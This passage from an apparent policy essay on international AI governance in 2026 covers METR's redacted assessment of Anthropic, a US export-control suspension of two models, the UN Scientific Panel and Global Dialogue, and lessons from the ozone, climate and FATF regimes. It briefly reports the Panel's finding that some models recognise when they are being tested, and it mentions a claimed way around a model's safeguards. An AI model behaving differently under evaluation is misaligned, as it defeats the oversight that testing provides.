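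Companies can attach conditions to the access they give outside assessors. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the non-profit METR, examines how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic gave METR an unusual degree of access but kept the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

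That is a reasonable concern, and a safety-minded government might share it. METR had also secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them, so readers at least know that much, but they cannot check the reasoning. A second opinion would be useful because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

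Models that a company uses internally are the hardest for outsiders to see. A developer can use a new model in its own research for weeks or months before releasing it, and may never release it. A regulator that waits for a product launch will miss this period, when a model could do most to speed up the development of the next one. California's SB-53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI convention does much less because it exempts research and development.

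Governments withhold information from each other too. The US government finalised a framework for reviewing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does prevent sharing, a foreign testing body that relies on a company's voluntary cooperation could lose its access without seeing the rule that caused this.

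### A same-day withdrawal

The events that led to the American framework tested the idea that public institutions lag behind AI companies by a fixed amount. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order instructed the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, then design a process for developers to voluntarily submit unreleased models. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The legal journal Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without statutory authority.

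The US government turned out to have another power it could use at once. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban extended to people inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the withdrawal less than seven hours after the directive arrived.

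The Commerce Department lifted the controls less than three weeks later, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The episode had already affected Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which on 26 June released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. A general release had to wait until the administration approved it in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

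A government can evidently act faster than AI develops under favourable conditions. Congress had passed the export control law years earlier, so no new law was needed. One department could decide without consulting other countries, and the company was in the United States. Few governments could do the same, because few have a frontier developer within their jurisdiction. A treaty body would have none of these advantages unless states had given it emergency powers in advance.

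The government's speed also did not close the other parts of the gap. The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood it to be about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the government published no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped a real danger or misread a technical demonstration. Previous cooperation did not protect anyone's access either. Anthropic had worked with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and a ban on all foreign nationals would, on its face, have covered the British testers too.

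Adam Conner, who wrote both the Lawfare and Center for American Progress articles, calls the result a de facto licensing system. His think tank firmly opposes the Trump administration, and he writes at length about the risk that a president could favour allies or punish critics. He still accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and he wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Axios' *AI+ Government* makes a similar but less partisan complaint that case-by-case interventions without clear rules leave companies uncertain. Other states could hardly rely on such a system, since it gives them no way to predict what Washington will do next time.

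### Do AI's effects arrive as fast as its abilities?

All these comparisons measure governments against the speed at which models improve. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think this is the wrong measure for most purposes. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of change in society depends more on how fast people and organisations change. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but patients would still have to wait for clinical trials that take years.

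If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the pace gap is smaller than the doubling times suggest, because regulators would have to keep up with how quickly hospitals, banks and schools adopt AI rather than with the growth in capabilities that METR measures. A labour ministry does not have to respond to a model on the day of its release if employers need five years to reorganise around it. Kapoor and colleagues still say that institutions need serious reform, and they ask which bottlenecks society should keep and which it should remove.

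The argument is convincing for effects that depend on wide adoption, but much less so for harms that need only one capable model and one determined user. Mythos alarmed officials because of what it could do to computer systems immediately, whether or not businesses had changed how they worked. Kapoor and colleagues partly allow for this. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call for more resilience, such as better defences against attacks. But they also argue that organisations change slowly, and organisations have to build those defences.

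This suggests different timetables for treaties on different subjects. Negotiators working on discrimination in hiring or on medical AI may have several years, about as long as a treaty normally takes. But those trying to prevent AI-assisted attacks, or to control research done by AI, would probably be too late if they started only once the danger was clear.

### When a company slows itself down

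The remaining remedy for the pacing problem is to slow the technology, which one company has done to a limited extent. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model do what its developers intend), while continuing smaller-scale research. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on AI capabilities.

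*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Nobody will be able to check this modelled estimate against what would have happened if Anthropic had kept to its schedule. It is plausible, though, that the postponement would be much shorter than six weeks, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use them when training starts, and the announcement does not bind any competitor.

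The delay may still help Anthropic. Six weeks is useful for fixing security problems or repeating a safety test, and the 14-day wait applies to internal use, which governments find hard to observe. But the delay gives public institutions very little time to catch up. Even if every leading company stopped completely for six weeks, the pause would cover about 3% of a four-year negotiation.

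## What can an advisory international body do in practice?

An advisory body can assess, report and recommend, but it cannot bind states, inspect companies or punish breaches. It could still help the many governments that cannot assess frontier AI themselves. In 2025 the United Nations created such a body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which completed its first working cycle in the summer of 2026. The Panel wrote a report in a few weeks, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva, and the meeting produced a non-binding summary. So far, scientific advice on AI has had its clearest effects on national law, through an older project, the International AI Safety Report.

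### A narrow mandate

The UN General Assembly created the Panel and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (Resolution 79/325), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Panel is to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and thematic briefs where it thinks they are needed. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the Panel also gives updates on its work up to twice a year and hears views on that work.

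The Panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research. It has no right to test a model or demand a company's documents, so it depends on what others have found and published. Because its reports must not be prescriptive, it cannot tell states which rules to adopt.

The resolution also limits both bodies to the non-military domain. The Panel therefore left out autonomous weapons and military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. This is a large omission for anyone hoping the Panel will prepare an agreement between the great powers, whose rivalry in AI is partly military. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Dialogue that AI crosses the line between civilian and military use, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

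### Choosing forty experts

The United Nations chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). They serve in a personal capacity from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote, but six months later it demanded a recorded vote on the appointments and opposed them. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American objection that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 states did not vote. The Inquirer reported that American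 allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying that he had close links with Russian institutions and helped to run a leading state-owned bank. Critics could raise similar questions about ties to business. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) states that Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba Cloud, and lists the Panel's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation. Such ties are hard to avoid because companies employ so many of the field's experts. The British representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

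### What the Panel found about governance

The Panel released its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July. Its central finding on governance is that by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it may be too late to act. The report calls this an evidence dilemma, and it closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma.

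The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from legislation to voluntary company commitments. It found them fragmented and concentrated at the corporate level. Few come with any measure of their real-world effect. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs, such as money spent or training courses held. The Panel warned that without better measurement, "governance risks becoming symbolic".

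It also found that AI companies largely design the safety tests they have to pass. Some developers have begun to hold back models that exceed a risk threshold, but they set the thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them. The Panel calls the independent institutions that could do so "embryonic".

None of this helps a government choose between a treaty and a voluntary code. The Panel said it could not yet judge with confidence how effective governance instruments are, and said only that a balanced approach would combine binding law with softer measures. It came closest to a recommendation when it called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, states and scientists. That may be right, but the Panel is itself a UN body and may be inclined to favour a UN platform.

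Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the United Nations transcript of the launch. She explained that 40 scientists who have to agree do not drift towards the most alarming claim, so the report contains the minimum they all accept. According to its disclaimer, however, the report reflects a broad consensus, and no member is expected to endorse every point. The search for agreement can remove reassuring claims as well as alarming ones, so the truth is not necessarily worse than the report describes.

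### Two days in Geneva

Five days later the Dialogue opened in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. All 193 member states were entitled to take part, but about 30 apparently sent no delegation.

At the Panel's launch, journalists repeatedly asked why it made no recommendations. One pointed out that the American government had restored access to Anthropic's Fable 5 the night before, and asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to analyse models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the prescribing would happen in Geneva, where states would take part. Guterres likewise said in the United Nations' *Press Conference with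 the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) that the Dialogue would begin to turn science into shared action.

The Panel had left policy to the Dialogue, but the Dialogue was not trying to settle it. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the Dialogue with Egriselda López of El Salvador, opened it by saying that the objective was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them". Guterres partly filled the gap with proposals of his own, such as common baselines for frontier systems and a pledge on child safety, but a Secretary-General's proposals are not binding.

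The co-chairs' summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces in outline, names four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so they need investment and cooperation.
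- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to convene.

Hardly any government would dispute these points, which commit states to nothing. They also omit the Panel's most worrying findings, that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking and that outsiders cannot properly check companies' safety claims. The four areas include neither control nor independent testing, although safe and trustworthy AI was one of the Dialogue's four themes.

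The preparations help to explain this. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group in the consultations to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking is sensible for a country with no computing infrastructure and few AI specialists, and most UN members are in that position.

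### How advice could change a decision

An advisory body can influence states it cannot command in several ways, the most basic of which is to supply a shared factual baseline. For example, a ministry drafting a law on AI agents may have to decide whether to accept companies' own test results. An official can cite the Panel's finding that some models recognise when someone is testing them, and ask for continued monitoring after release without first proving that the problem exists. Two governments that accept the same finding can also focus their negotiations on how to respond.

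The International AI Safety Report seems to have had an effect of this kind. Tanner and colleagues, summarising an anonymised discussion among policy specialists on 23 July 2026, write that California's SB-53 drew on it, and on a report by the state's own experts, for its rules on reporting incidents. Participants also said that the international report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. The Chinese example is second-hand, and lawmakers could have arrived at similar categories independently. If it is correct, however, two rival jurisdictions now describe AI risks in partly the same terms, which would make a later agreement easier to draft.

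The baseline is only as good as the evidence behind it. A panel that summarises published research will tend to miss what companies do not publish, including what their unreleased models can do.

The Panel's advice will also lag behind the technology. The Panel wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half, unusually fast for the UN, using figures that ran to May 2026. At the doubling times the report cites, AI will be handling tasks roughly three to eight times as long by May 2027, when the Dialogue next meets, as it was a year earlier. Thematic briefs could shorten the delay, but only for the subjects they cover.

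**Agenda-setting** requires less precision. Once an international body has published a brief on a subject and diplomats have scheduled a session on it, every ministry that plans to attend needs a position, so officials who had never considered the question have to consult colleagues and write one. The Panel plans briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, among other subjects.

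It is hard to tell when this has worked. Child protection featured in the Panel's report, in Guterres's speech and in the co-chairs' summary, but G7 leaders had promised coordinated action against AI-generated abuse material in June, before the report came out. States also keep control of the agenda. They wrote the Dialogue's themes into the resolution, and they can leave a subject out, as they did with military AI.

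A body can also **compare what states do**. If it published a regular table of which governments require incident reports or independent tests, a government near the bottom would have to explain itself to its parliament and its neighbours. The Panel has not done this. Its report compares countries by computing power and the number of models they produce, but does not grade their conduct. When a journalist asked how India was doing, Bengio said the report was global and did not look at particular countries.

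Comparison would need common definitions, and these barely exist. Even within one country, California and New York have had to coordinate on what counts as an AI incident. Comparison would also need governments willing to be compared. In May 2026 the G7 updated the reporting framework under its Hiroshima Process, but the leaders' declarations the following month did not mention the process.

Most governments asked for **help for states without expertise**. A regulator with no trained specialists has to take a supplier's word, but two or three are enough to question the supplier's claims or refuse to buy a system that does not work in the local language. UN agencies provide more of this help than the Panel does. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official counted 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN entities, of which only 87 involved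 more than one entity. The portfolio was mostly AI tools and research products, with comparatively little training.

Money is the main constraint. Guterres told the Dialogue that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in a year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. More than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on capacity-building, but he had not yet submitted his proposal for a Global Fund for AI to the General Assembly. Other sponsors may move faster. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and presents as a way to help countries build their own AI capability. Some specialists in the July discussion dismissed it as a public relations exercise, and thought that China had so far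 helped other countries more by releasing open models than by making diplomatic commitments.

Finally, a UN body can lend legitimacy to findings. A finding by an American government institute may look self-serving in Beijing, as may a Chinese institute's finding in Washington. One by scientists from 37 countries is harder to dismiss, and a minister who wants to regulate can cite it against opponents at home. Ressa argued that the report is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it prescribes nothing.

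Governments and institutions seem to take from the report what suits them. China had asked the Panel in February to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and Fudan University's commentary praised the report for placing the Global South at the centre of governance and for recognising Chinese open models. In Geneva, the EU stressed the need for a credible scientific baseline, while the American speaker, a White House adviser, talked about adoption and economic growth. The United States has most of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, and its government opposes the Panel's existence. The resolution does not oblige it or any other state to reply to the report.

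### Two other sources of international advice

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN Panel and has a narrower subject, the risks of advanced general-purpose AI. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes the report's first year. The British government set the procedures on its own and gave full editorial control to the chair, who was also Bengio. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record dissent. Ireland's representative dissented, objecting that the general tone was "excessively negative". The writers used only published sources and had no way to take in classified or proprietary data.

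Its 2026 edition appeared some months before the UN Panel's report, which relied on it heavily. The Panel cites it on the evidence dilemma, the weakness of existing governance instruments, and the extent to which assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Specialists in the July discussion saw growing agreement between international forums about AI's risks and partly credited the two reports. That agreement is politically useful, but the reports do not independently confirm each other, since the Panel's report draws on the earlier one and Bengio is both the earlier report's first-named author and the Panel's co-chair.

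The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects public institutes that test advanced models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Each institute answers to its own government, and none can give orders to another. Their advantage is that developers give them access to models. In May 2026, for example, the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. It had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI earlier.

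| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who controls it** | The General Assembly sets the mandate and appoints the experts, who write the text | The chair controls the text, under procedures set by the UK (as of 2024) | National governments, each through its own institute |
| **What access it has** | Existing research | Published sources only (as of 2024) | Unreleased models, where companies agree |
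| **Output in 2026** | Preliminary report, July | A new edition, which the UN Panel cites | Members' own work, such as CAISI's three new testing agreements |

An institute can therefore learn things that neither report could contain, but it has no duty to share them with other countries. Its access is also insecure. The American executive order of June 2026 gave the lead on pre-release access to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and left CAISI's parent body with a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new arrangement would be linked to CAISI's testing or run separately.

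*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the institutes' work to the UN Panel. This could give the Panel better evidence and bring more countries into decisions about what the institutes measure. Companies and governments would first have to agree on what the Panel may see and publish. One possible starting point, from the July discussion, is to separate what companies should disclose to everyone from what they should disclose only to evaluators and institutions.

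### Should governments approve the text?

Pouget and colleagues drew on a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The UN had not yet designed its panel, and one of the main choices was whether the scientists' reports should need government approval.

Scientists working without government officials can publish quickly and report findings that governments dislike. But a government that had no part in the text can easily disown it. If officials negotiate the wording, their governments have already accepted the findings by the time they are published, and the officials get to know the people they may later negotiate rules with. Negotiating the wording takes time, however. The UN's climate panel, where governments approve a summary line by line, typically needs five to seven years for a report. Governments can also soften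 the wording to suit their political interests, particularly where the science is uncertain, as it is on how likely future scenarios are.

Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single process could be fast, rigorous, broad and politically accepted at once. They recommended that the UN run a slow, wide-ranging assessment with governments deeply involved, and that a separate body publish a yearly report by independent scientists that covers only advanced AI. They warned that a UN process led only by scientists might dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings.

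The UN chose something close to what they had warned against: a yearly report on a wide range of subjects, written by scientists, that does not need government approval. Bengio defends the choice by distinguishing truth from preferences. He said at the launch that mixing the two distorts the truth, and gave the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries as an example.

The first report only partly supports the warning about dilution. It covers topics from crop forecasts to mental health chatbots, and only a small part of it discusses losing control of AI. Yet participants in the July discussion credited it with extending the UN's work on AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security.

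The UN may also have had little alternative to doing without line-by-line approval by governments. A report that took five years to approve would describe models no longer in use. Line-by-line approval would also have let the United States, which considers the whole exercise illegitimate, weaken or delay every sentence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which working groups of scientists would report twice a year and an advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. Governments could then record their objections without stopping publication, which would suit a field where some of the most important disagreements are about facts.

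### Groundwork or the appearance of action?

Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI and co-led the Dialogue's session on safety, believes that shared scientific foundations make durable action possible. Her example is aviation, where governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944 and replaced a patchwork of national rules with one global framework. Accident rates then fell sharply. But this example supports agreeing on common rules, and creating an organisation to maintain them, more than it supports starting with a scientific report. Pouget and colleagues argue more cautiously that shared understanding has been necessary for progress on problems such as climate change and radiation but does not guarantee cooperation.

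Advisory bodies may instead let governments appear to act. A minister can endorse four areas of convergence in Geneva without having to implement anything at home. The EU's representative warned the Dialogue against a race to the bottom in the same summer that the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The EU had its own reasons for the delay, but the Dialogue gave it no cause to reconsider. Participants in the July discussion found the Geneva talks abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much that autumn unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

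The suspicion counts against the Panel only if the Panel is taking the place of something stronger, and there is little sign that it is. The American government called even a panel without powers an overreach, so the realistic alternative in 2025 was probably no UN body on AI rather than a treaty. The danger would be greater if governments began to cite the Panel's continuing work as a reason to postpone rules. The evidence dilemma makes such delay tempting, because governments can always wait for another report.

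Governments' spending and legislation will be better evidence than their speeches. They could pay into the Global Fund for AI or give independent evaluators a legal right of access to models. The Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027, for its second session. The meeting coincides with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states first promised to create both bodies. The Panel's first comprehensive report is planned for the same year (United Nations, 2026). The Dialogue currently has no mandate beyond its second session, while the Panel's members serve until February 2029. Unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue, the members will serve their last 21 months without the forum that was supposed to turn their findings into policy.

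## When has scientific advice led to binding rules?

Scientists' warnings about ozone depletion led to a treaty under which states have phased out nearly all the chemicals responsible. Equally thorough advice on climate change has produced much weaker obligations. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Basel Committee issue standards that have no legal force of their own, but they have got most governments to write those standards into national law.

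Whether scientific advice led to binding rules depended more on how much a government would lose by following or ignoring it than on the quality of the advice, which made little difference. In this respect, AI resembles climate change more than ozone depletion, although the small number of companies developing frontier AI should make it easier to regulate.

### Ozone: a treaty signed before the proof

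In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and electronics. Most gases break down or rain out in the lower atmosphere, but CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and releases chlorine. A year earlier, two other scientists had suggested that chlorine in the stratosphere would destroy ozone for decades. Ozone blocks ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer.

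In 1977, before the science was confirmed, the US Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, so the agency did not have to prove harm. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, sees this as an attempt to balance scientific uncertainty against the risks of inaction. He was the chief American negotiator of the treaty, so he knows the history well but has an interest in presenting it as a success.

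In 1984 American agencies, two UN bodies and the European Commission started a joint assessment of the ozone layer. About 150 scientists of various nationalities worked on it for more than a year, and their report of nearly 1,100 pages gave governments a common set of data to argue from. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s.

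States signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, when the evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone was still incomplete. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the mid-latitudes, and most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Hard evidence came six months later. Governments can therefore accept binding rules before the science is certain, at least when other conditions are favourable.

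### Why the CFC producers gave way

The main opponent of controls was the European Community, which relied largely on data from a few chemical companies. Benedick recalls coming across an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. The British government stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had discovered the hole, and American chemical companies paid for it instead because they wanted the question settled one way or the other.

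In September 1986 an American coalition of CFC producers and users accepted international controls. Benedick calls American industry pragmatic, but the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress in 1987 that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis, and that its chairman wrote to the Senate that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. The two accounts are compatible, because the coalition had accepted a limit on growth, not a phase-out. The coalition also had a commercial reason to prefer a treaty, since a national law would have restrained American companies but not their European competitors.

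DuPont, which had about a quarter of the world market for CFCs in the late 1970s, also identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news outlet. But the replacement cost more, and DuPont cut back its research in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. Once the treaty was signed, companies could be sure that the CFC market would shrink. Four months later, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington, and AT&T soon announced a circuit-board cleaner derived from citrus fruit. Within weeks of the hard evidence in March 1988, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

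The Protocol required its parties to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and later to stop selling to them. Poorer countries had less reason to care about the problem, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick early on, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The treaty gave these countries extra time to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay for their transition.

The first treaty on ozone, the Vienna Convention, dealt only with research, cooperation and monitoring. The Protocol added controls that the parties could adjust as the science developed, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes. Scientific advice continued after the signing, and standing panels now report to the parties on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, according to the EPA. The negotiators began with eight chemicals, five CFCs and three fire-suppressing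 halons, according to an oral history from ADST, which records diplomats' careers. The list has since grown to more than 90.

The panels and the parties also made mistakes. As Cihon and colleagues point out, the Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties did not agree to phase them down until 2016.

Late in the negotiations over the Montreal Protocol, some officials in the Reagan administration tried to reverse American support for strong controls, arguing that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress and the press ridiculed them, and Reagan personally confirmed his support for the controls. With a different president, the same science might have led to a much weaker treaty.

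### Climate: stronger science, weaker duties

The ozone negotiations helped inspire the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In the summer of 1987, Benedick recommended that the United States propose an official international assessment of climate science to replace the reports of a small, largely self-selected group. Some officials hostile to environmental regulation supported the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science, and environmental groups opposed it for the same reason.

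Governments created the IPCC in 1988. For each report, volunteer scientists review published research and write long chapters, which other experts and governments comment on. Up to 195 governments approve the summary line by line, according to Pouget and colleagues, and they can remove material they dislike. In 2014, they took out charts that grouped emissions by countries' income. The charts stayed in the underlying chapters, which governments accept without negotiating each sentence.

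The IPCC's confidence has grown with each major report, but the duties that states accepted afterwards have not become steadily stricter.

| IPCC report | What it concluded about warming | Next treaty | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Emissions will warm the planet, but the warming so far could be natural | Framework Convention, 1992 | Industrialised countries aim to return to 1990 emissions, with no binding target |
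| 1995 | The evidence suggests a human influence | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Industrialised countries must cut emissions by about 5% on average |
| 2013–14 | Humans are extremely likely to be the main cause since 1950 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | Every party must submit targets, but chooses them itself and need not reach them |
| 2021–23 | Human influence is unequivocal | None so far | No new treaty duties |

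The Kyoto Protocol, the only climate treaty with binding numerical emissions cuts, followed a scientific report that was still fairly cautious about the cause of warming. The Paris Agreement came later, when the science was more certain, and covers far more countries, but it does not set binding cuts. This sequence is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments hold back mainly because the science is unclear.

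Cost better explains why climate science has not led to stricter treaties. In the 1990s fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy and the alternatives were expensive, so a serious emissions target affected almost every business and household. The climate treaties also imposed no trade penalty on countries that stayed out. Solar power now costs about 90% less than in 2010, which has evidently made it easier for countries to act. Many are installing it quickly, but they have not accepted stricter treaty duties as a result.

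Scientific advice can also influence legal duties through the courts. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion that states have obligations to protect the climate under both treaties and customary law, and that they are not completely free to set their own Paris targets. The court treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science. The opinion does not bind states, but national courts can rely on it. The IPCC's work may therefore make existing duties more precise even if governments never negotiate new ones.

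### Two explanations of when advice works

The political scientist Peter Haas explained the ozone treaty through the influence of an **epistemic community**, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. When a problem is new and technical, officials do not know what their country's interests are, so they turn to these experts, who gain influence by advising ministries, working inside them and joining delegations. In the ozone case, atmospheric scientists and officials in American agencies and the UN's environment programme held similar views and promoted controls together.

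This explanation fits the United States well. It fits Britain less well, because British scientists discovered the ozone hole while their government was fighting controls on CFCs. Expert networks seem to have the most influence where no powerful industry has already shaped the government's view of its own interests.

Cash and co-authors (2003) argued that three qualities make scientific assessments influential. An assessment has *credibility* if its evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate, *salience* if it answers questions that decision-makers face, and *legitimacy* if those affected believe its producers treated different views and interests fairly. These qualities can conflict. For example, involving more governments may increase an assessment's legitimacy but also delay it, which makes it less salient.

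Benedick's account of his tactics is largely about credibility. He insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, so that opponents had nothing easy to attack. He thinks some climate campaigners later provoked a reaction from industry by exaggerating.

By these criteria, the International AI Safety Report is more salient to governments worried about advanced models, and the UN Panel has a broader claim to legitimacy. However, the IPCC does well on all three criteria, and its assessments have not led to strong obligations. Cash and co-authors help explain whether governments will listen to an assessment, but whether governments then bind themselves also depends on other factors.

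### How the FATF puts pressure on a state

The FATF's standards against money laundering and terrorist financing are technical rather than scientific, and they are soft law. The *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. Members still commit to implementing the standards and to letting each other review how well they do so. Regional partner bodies review most other countries.

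Monaco, which was on the FATF's "grey list" from June 2024 to October 2026, shows how the process works:

1. **Review.** A team of about five experts examines a country's laws and visits for around ten working days to see whether they work in practice. At least 27 weeks later, the member states discuss the team's report.
2. **Listing.** If they find serious weaknesses, they can put the country under increased monitoring, which is the grey list's official name. The government commits to an action plan with deadlines. Monaco did so in June 2024.
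3. **Other countries' laws.** The EU uses the FATF's lists as the baseline for its own list of high-risk countries, according to the European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why*. Banks in the EU must make extra checks on business involving those countries. Monaco joined the EU list in August 2025.
4. **Banks.** Many banks and payment companies enter the grey list into automated compliance systems. A listing can then trigger closer checks, lower limits on transactions, or the end of a relationship with a local bank.
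5. **Removal.** The government carries out its plan and the FATF sends people to check. Monaco gave its investigating judges and financial intelligence unit more resources, and seized more property suspected to come from crime. It left the list together with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported.

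The third step goes further than the FATF asks. The FATF does not call for enhanced checks on grey-listed countries and does not want banks to cut off whole classes of customers (*grey list*, 2026). EU law requires enhanced checks anyway. The EU list covers only non-members, so it never included Bulgaria, an EU member that spent three years on the FATF's grey list.

### Does the grey list change anything?

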